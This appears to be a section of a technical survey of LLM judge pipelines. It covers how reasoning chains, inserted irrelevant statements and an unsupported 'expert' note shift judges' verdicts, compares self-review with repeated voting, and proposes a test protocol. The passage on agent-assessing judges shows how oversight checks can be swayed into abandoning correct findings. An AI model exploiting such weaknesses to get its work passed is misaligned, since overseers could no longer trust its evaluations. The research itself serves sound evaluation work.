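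Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, isolated this effect by having judges give a verdict without reasoning of their own. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. The table covers 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. They report errors as shares of all answers, so the acceptance rates are calculated from those shares and the numbers of right and wrong answers.

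| Judge | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Verdicts correct, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 58% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 54% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 76% → 84% |

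The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can use the reasoning as evidence, but the acceptance rates only partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 62 to 48 points, so it became worse at telling them apart. Its accuracy rose only because most answers were wrong, and a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap grew from 46 to 52 points, which may be a small but real improvement.

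The opposite happened on GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right. The reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. Such a study should therefore report how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, or use equal numbers of each.

More polished reasoning also affected the stronger judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

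The effect does not seem to depend on where the reasoning came from. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. As an outside judge of its own answers, it accepted 61.7% with the reasoning included and 53.7% without it. Keeping the reasoning in the prompt may also make a model more likely to accept its own answer.

Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning while leaving the answers unchanged. They inserted four irrelevant statements at the beginning or end of the reasoning. Some were true, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and others were false, such as that it does so every 100 days. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted from a set in which 44.8% were correct.

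| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | True statements, start | True statements, end | False statements, start | False statements, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

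Inserting statements that had no bearing on whether an answer was right made DeepSeek-V3.1 go from accepting about a quarter of the answers to rejecting almost all of them. True statements were enough to cause most of the drop. False ones lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance further, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with false statements at the start than with true ones. The judges seem to have reacted mainly to the interruption, which in most cases had a larger effect at the start than at the end. They were partly grading how the reasoning read, although they were asked to decide whether the answer was correct.

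### Solving the problem, applying the criteria or checking the verdict

A judge's own reasoning could improve its verdicts in at least three ways. The judge may solve the problem and pick the answer that matches its solution. It may work out what a good answer requires and compare both answers with that. Or it may reach a tentative verdict, check it and revise it. Only the last is self-evaluation. Switching the reasoning mode on adds all three at once, so we can't tell from the 10-point gain on RewardBench which of them matters.

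With reasoning off, Jayarao and colleagues also gave the 4B judge either a rubric, which lists what to look for, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the change in accuracy from the plain prompt, in percentage points.

| Addition | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | +8.8 | +11.2 | +1.5 |
| Reference answer | +10.3 | +5.8 | +8.6 |
| Reasoning mode | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |

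On Safety, the rubric helped about three times as much as the reasoning mode. The judge apparently lacked the criteria, and reasoning did not supply them. However, the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so the rubrics may also have shown the judge how the benchmark was labeled. On Reasoning, the rubric helped little, but a reference answer gave almost half the gain of the reasoning mode. Part of that mode's gain therefore seems to come from having a solution. That part could be more than half, because some reference answers may have been wrong and the judge had no room to compare them with the candidates step by step.

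*Multi-Crit* provides evidence that thinking helps a judge in ways beyond solving the problem. In its reasoning tasks, both responses are correct or both are incorrect, so a judge can't choose between them by matching final answers. Thinking still raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 3.9 points. When one response was better on one criterion and worse on another, thinking raised how often the judge got both criteria right from 28.8% to 39.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Solving the problem could still have helped the judge find faults in the responses' reasoning, but the second result suggests that the judge also got better at judging the criteria separately.

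Feng and colleagues found a similar effect when a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers. This reduced order-related inconsistency by 16.1%. None of these experiments tests whether judges benefit from checking their own verdicts.

A further ablation could separate the three explanations by giving the same judge different parts of its own reasoning. In every condition except the last, the judge would have to give its verdict immediately.

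| What the judge has before its verdict | What an improvement over the first row would indicate |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | (starting point) |
| Its own solution, written before it saw the answers | Solving the problem helps |
| Its own criteria, written before it saw the answers | Stating the criteria helps |
| Its reasoning up to its first tentative verdict | Reasoning helps even without a later check |
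| Its full reasoning | The total effect |

The difference between the last two rows would measure the benefit of continuing after the first verdict. Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison by stopping a model at its first candidate answer. Suppose accuracy is 77% with nothing added, 90% with the judge's own solution, 95% at the first tentative verdict and 96% with full reasoning. Solving could then explain 13 points of the 19-point gain, and self-checking at most 1. The parts need not add up to the total, because a judge may need both a solution and clear criteria before either helps.

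The experiment would also need a placebo, such as the judge's solution to a different question of similar length, and would need to count how many tentative verdicts the full reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong. Running the same conditions on pairs where both answers are correct or both are incorrect would show how much of the benefit remains when the judge's solution cannot determine which answer is better.

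## Testing second reviews and repeated votes in judges

After a judge gives its first verdict, a developer can use more compute on the same item in two ways. In a second review, the judge reads its verdict and the reasons it gave, then keeps or changes the verdict. In a repeated vote, the judge evaluates the item from scratch several times and the pipeline returns the most common verdict.

A second review depends on self-evaluation, because the judge has to tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones. If 90% of the first verdicts are right, the review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is more than nine times the share of right verdicts it overturns. A repeated vote doesn't require the judge to evaluate its earlier verdicts. It helps when the judge's errors vary between runs and the right verdict is usually the most common.

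### A judge that reviews its own verdict

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a meta-judge, or "judge of judges", as a model that evaluates other judges' verdicts. The second-level judge that Biskupski and Kleber tested in March 2026 is a special case in which the same model gives the first verdict and then evaluates it. They used three open-weight models (Mistral-NeMo 12B, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model first classified answers with one of three prompts. The basic prompt described the task, the second added detailed criteria, and the third also included worked examples. The answers came from eight datasets with 534 human-labelled entries in total, covering harmful content, jailbreaks, truthfulness and other categories.

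The review lowered F1 for nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash with detailed criteria was one of the few exceptions, and it improved only minimally. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 on average across the prompts and datasets. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B lost the most. Qwen fell from 0.87 to 0.59 and Gemma from 0.90 to 0.72, according to an automated summary of the paper rather than the paper itself.

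Some of Qwen's loss came from badly formatted replies. It produced many more of these as a reviewer on the jailbreak items, which contain two question-answer pairs each, and the truthfulness items, which include reference answers. These datasets had the longest inputs. Biskupski and Kleber mention no similar increase for Gemma, so its loss more likely came from changing right verdicts to wrong ones. The losses of 0.01 may be noise, because when the researchers repeated the first-stage judging five times at temperature 0, agreement between runs was as low as 95.5% for one combination of model and prompt.

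F1 alone can't separate Qwen's losses from changed judgments from its losses from unreadable replies, but counts could. Suppose 450 of 500 first verdicts are right. The review then corrects 8 wrong verdicts, changes 15 right ones to wrong, and returns 30 unreadable replies, 27 of them on items the judge first got right. The number of right verdicts falls by 34, to 416. Changed judgments account for a net loss of 7, and unreadable replies for the other 27. Keeping the first verdict whenever the second reply is unreadable would bring the total back to 443, still below the original 450.

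Biskupski and Kleber also tried putting the self-check inside the first call. The judge wrote its own answer to the user's question, compared the given answer with it, and then checked its evaluation for errors before giving a verdict. This prompt used more tokens than the detailed criteria alone and generally gave worse and less consistent results, so the researchers dropped it after the first stage.

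They conclude that second-level judging is ineffective. Their results support this for the smaller models but are weak evidence about current ones. The study used one review prompt and models from 2024, and it did not count how many wrong verdicts the review corrected or how many correct ones it overturned. It also had no repeated-vote condition, so it doesn't show what the extra calls could have achieved as repeated votes.

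### Counting fresh verdicts

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated votes on a harder task, ranking several responses by how well they follow an instruction. Each of its 842 instructions has a checklist of constraints, such as a length limit or a required tone. One model wrote all the responses to a given instruction, which reduces differences in style. Human annotators, or scripts where available, determined which constraints each response met. A response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

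The judge ranks the responses in one of two ways. In constraint assessment, it decides whether a response meets each constraint, and the response's score is the share of constraints it meets. In overall assessment, the judge compares the responses in pairs without the checklist, and a rating formula turns the results into a ranking.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the judge's ranking matches the labels. If C is the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order and D is the number it puts in the wrong order, then without ties the correlation is

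(C − D)/(C + D).

An instruction has about 11 labelled pairs on average. A judge that orders 8 of them correctly and 3 incorrectly scores (8 − 3)/11, or 0.45. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Wen and colleagues use τ_b, a version that also adjusts for ties.

The table shows the correlations for two open-weight judges. All votes used the models' thinking mode.

| Verdicts per decision | Qwen3-32B, constraints | Qwen3-32B, overall | GLM-4.6, constraints | GLM-4.6, overall |
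|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking off | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| 7 | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

Three votes improved every correlation, by 0.013 to 0.038. Going from three to seven added at most 0.024, and correlations were slightly lower with nine votes than with seven in every column. Most of the improvement came from the first five votes.

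The paper's percentages also make the gains look larger than they are. Five votes raised Qwen's overall score by 27.9%, from 0.129 to 0.165. Ignoring ties, the judge went from ordering about 56% of pairs correctly to about 58%. GLM-4.6's largest gain, from 0.422 to 0.484, is equivalent to going from about 71% to 74%. GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 0.519, with a single verdict per constraint, and human annotators reached 0.755.

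As with repeated scoring of answers, voting removes inconsistency but leaves bias, and these judges had a clear bias toward missing constraint violations. The F1 for detecting violations was 0.531 for GLM-4.6 and 0.336 for Qwen3-32B. Extra votes cannot catch a violation that a judge misses in most runs, which may be why voting on constraints helped Qwen less than GLM.

A majority vote also discards information. If one response meets a constraint in four of seven verdicts and another meets it in all seven, the majority vote treats them as equal on that constraint. Averaging the verdicts would give them scores of 0.57 and 1. The comparison doesn't include averaging, which might increase the gains a little without requiring more verdicts.

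### Listing counterevidence and ruling against it

A review that identifies a problem is useful only if it changes the verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that often fail to make this change. The judges check factual claims against a fixed set of evidence and can return "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The benchmark's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

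Xu tested four newer judges on 150 claims labeled "conflicting". The judges wrongly chose a side on 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the prompt described that label in detail and gave three examples.

In a second condition, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. In a new call, it then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. The table counts the conflicting claims on which a judge chose a side. Separate columns count claims fixed and claims newly wrong, as with repairs and breakages.

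| Judge | Chose a side, without → with list | Fixed | Newly wrong | Chose a side despite listing opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 → 27 | 24 | 7 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 → 33 | 20 | 8 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 → 58 | 30 | 16 | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 → 37 | 14 | 19 | 13 of 37 |

In about two thirds of the remaining errors by GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the judge had listed evidence against its verdict before giving it. The median number of opposing items was two. Listing evidence still helped three of the four judges, though GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly because it chose the "conflicting" label more often. Listing evidence removed 17 of its errors on conflicting claims but added 11 on the 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

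A list could include weak counterevidence that the judge was right to discount, so Xu also asked the judges directly, in a fresh call, whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. They answered yes on only 8% and 12% of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other two judges failed a validity check Xu had set in advance, so their answers are not reliable. The direct question may also have drawn the judge's attention to a conflict it had not considered when it gave its verdict.

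The prompt's wording had a larger effect than the list. With a neutral prompt that only briefly explained each label, the four judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. A developer whose judge makes this error should therefore improve the criteria before adding another step.

Majority voting can hide a problem that one judge has detected. Xu examined 27 errors that the three-model panel made by majority vote. All three models chose the same wrong side in 14 of them, and in the other 13, two models outvoted one that had declined to choose a side. The panel's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0% when it returned "conflicting" whenever any model did, but its accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

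Two features of the study limit these results. Xu turned off or minimised reasoning in the four judges, which might otherwise have connected the counterevidence to their verdicts. The labels are also uncertain. In a trial review, two people choosing among five labels agreed on only 10 of 20 claims, so some apparent errors may be defensible.

### How an earlier opinion steers a judge with tools

A second-level judge sees an earlier verdict before reaching its own. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) measured how much that earlier verdict affects judges that can investigate for themselves. These judges assess whether an AI agent completed a task, and they can read the full record of the agent's actions, run code, query databases and inspect files.

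Each judge first assessed an item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the three runs with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Using a majority of three in both conditions reduced the influence of variation between single runs on the results. The note contained no evidence, yet all four judges reversed some of their correct verdicts on all five datasets, with the share reaching up to 40% depending on the judge and dataset.

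In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without an expert's note, the judge checked the database, found all 200 records and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. When given an expert's note saying that the agent had failed, the judge ran similar checks and again found all 200 records, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with 0.70 confidence.

Three language models classified the overturned verdicts. They attributed 67% and 75% of those from two Claude judges to the judge reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason to change the verdict. One of the Claude judges was also one of the three classifiers, so these percentages are less certain than the overturned verdicts themselves, which the researchers scored against automatic checks.

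The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. Harder items may require more steps, so this doesn't show that investigating more caused the changes. But it suggests that a long investigation doesn't guarantee an independent verdict.

The source of the opinion matters for pipelines. In a related test with one judge, a claim attributed to an expert had the largest effect. A claim attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest effect, but it was still substantial. A note that named a source without making a claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

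The notes always contradicted the judge's verdict, so the flip rates overstate the harm from a first reviewer who is usually right. Pooled over the datasets, the notes overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose a judge with these rates is right 80% of the time, and a first reviewer is independently right with probability q. If only conflicting opinions change verdicts, showing the judge the reviewer's opinion corrects 0.2 × q × 0.30 of all verdicts and makes 0.8 × (1 − q) × 0.18 of them wrong. These are equal at q ≈ 0.71, so a reviewer who is right more often than that improves the judge's accuracy.

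A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the two rates to 5% and 12%. The earlier opinion would then add 1.8 points instead of 4.0 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and subtract 0.8 points instead of 4.2 if the reviewer is right half the time. The instruction is therefore useful mainly when earlier reviews are poor or of unknown quality.

The calculation does not apply to a model reviewing its own verdict, because the first and second verdicts are not independent. The model is likely to repeat its errors, and seeing its first verdict may make that more likely.

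### A test protocol for a judge pipeline

None of these experiments compares a second review with a repeated vote at equal compute. A developer can make this comparison by running several conditions on the same labelled items, each starting from the same stored first verdicts.

In the key condition, the second call receives the review instructions, the question and the answers, but not the first verdict or its reasons. If this call does as well as a review that includes the verdict, the gain comes from the new prompt or the second attempt and is not evidence of self-evaluation. Changing the prompt can matter a lot. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, switching between three prompts changed Qwen2.5-7B's average F1 by 8.4 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's changed by less than one point.

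Running the original prompt again measures how many verdicts change without a review. All conditions should use the same provider and settings, because switching providers can be enough to change verdicts. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two providers with the same prompt and greedy decoding, the verdicts matched on only 78% of claims.

For pairs of answers, the whole pipeline should run in both answer orders, with the order unchanged between the first verdict and the review. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of judges on mathematical problems, also averages over both orders. If a judge always picks the first answer and the review always switches to the second, the two orders together produce one repair and one breakage per pair, and accuracy does not change. If the test used only one order, and the better answer happened to come second more often, the review would appear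 to help.

When a judge chooses between two verdicts, taking two votes and breaking ties at random gives the same expected accuracy as one vote. So if a review takes as much compute as the first verdict, voting with equal compute has no advantage over a single verdict. If the review is longer, the comparison can use three or more votes. In the invented example below, a first verdict takes 200 generated tokens and a review takes 400. The judge assesses 500 pairs in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per condition.

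| Condition | Tokens per final verdict | Repaired | Broken | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 200 | – | – | 800 |
| Original prompt again, new verdict kept | 400 | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Review with first verdict hidden | 600 | 70 | 50 | 820 |
| Review with first verdict shown | 600 | 45 | 20 | 825 |
| Vote over the first verdict and two fresh ones | 600 | 30 | 10 | 820 |

The self-review condition in the fourth row gains 25 right verdicts, while the hidden-verdict condition and the vote each gain 20. Reporting the fourth row alone would therefore credit self-review with too much of the gain. The vote changes a first verdict only if both fresh ones disagree with it, so it repairs fewer wrong verdicts than a single new run but breaks far fewer right ones. When the judge was shown its first verdict, it also broke fewer right verdicts but repaired fewer wrong ones. A paired test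 is needed to tell whether the remaining difference of 5 is real. Because the two orders of a pair are not independent, a bootstrap should resample whole pairs.

A test should count unreadable replies separately and also report the score when the pipeline falls back on the first verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that simple agreement with the labels does not correct for chance, so it overstates how well judges discriminate. If 90% of answers are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance), gives that judge 0 because chance agreement is also 90%.

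A final condition can test the judge's self-evaluation more directly by planting verdicts. The reviewer sees each item twice, once with the right verdict and once with the wrong one, each with reasons of similar length that the same model wrote. In ordinary reviews, wrong first verdicts occur mostly on hard items, so it is difficult to separate the reviewer's ability from the difficulty of the items. Planting solves this by pairing right and wrong verdicts on the same items. If the reviewer accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 85% of the wrong ones, it mostly accepts verdicts whether or not they are right.
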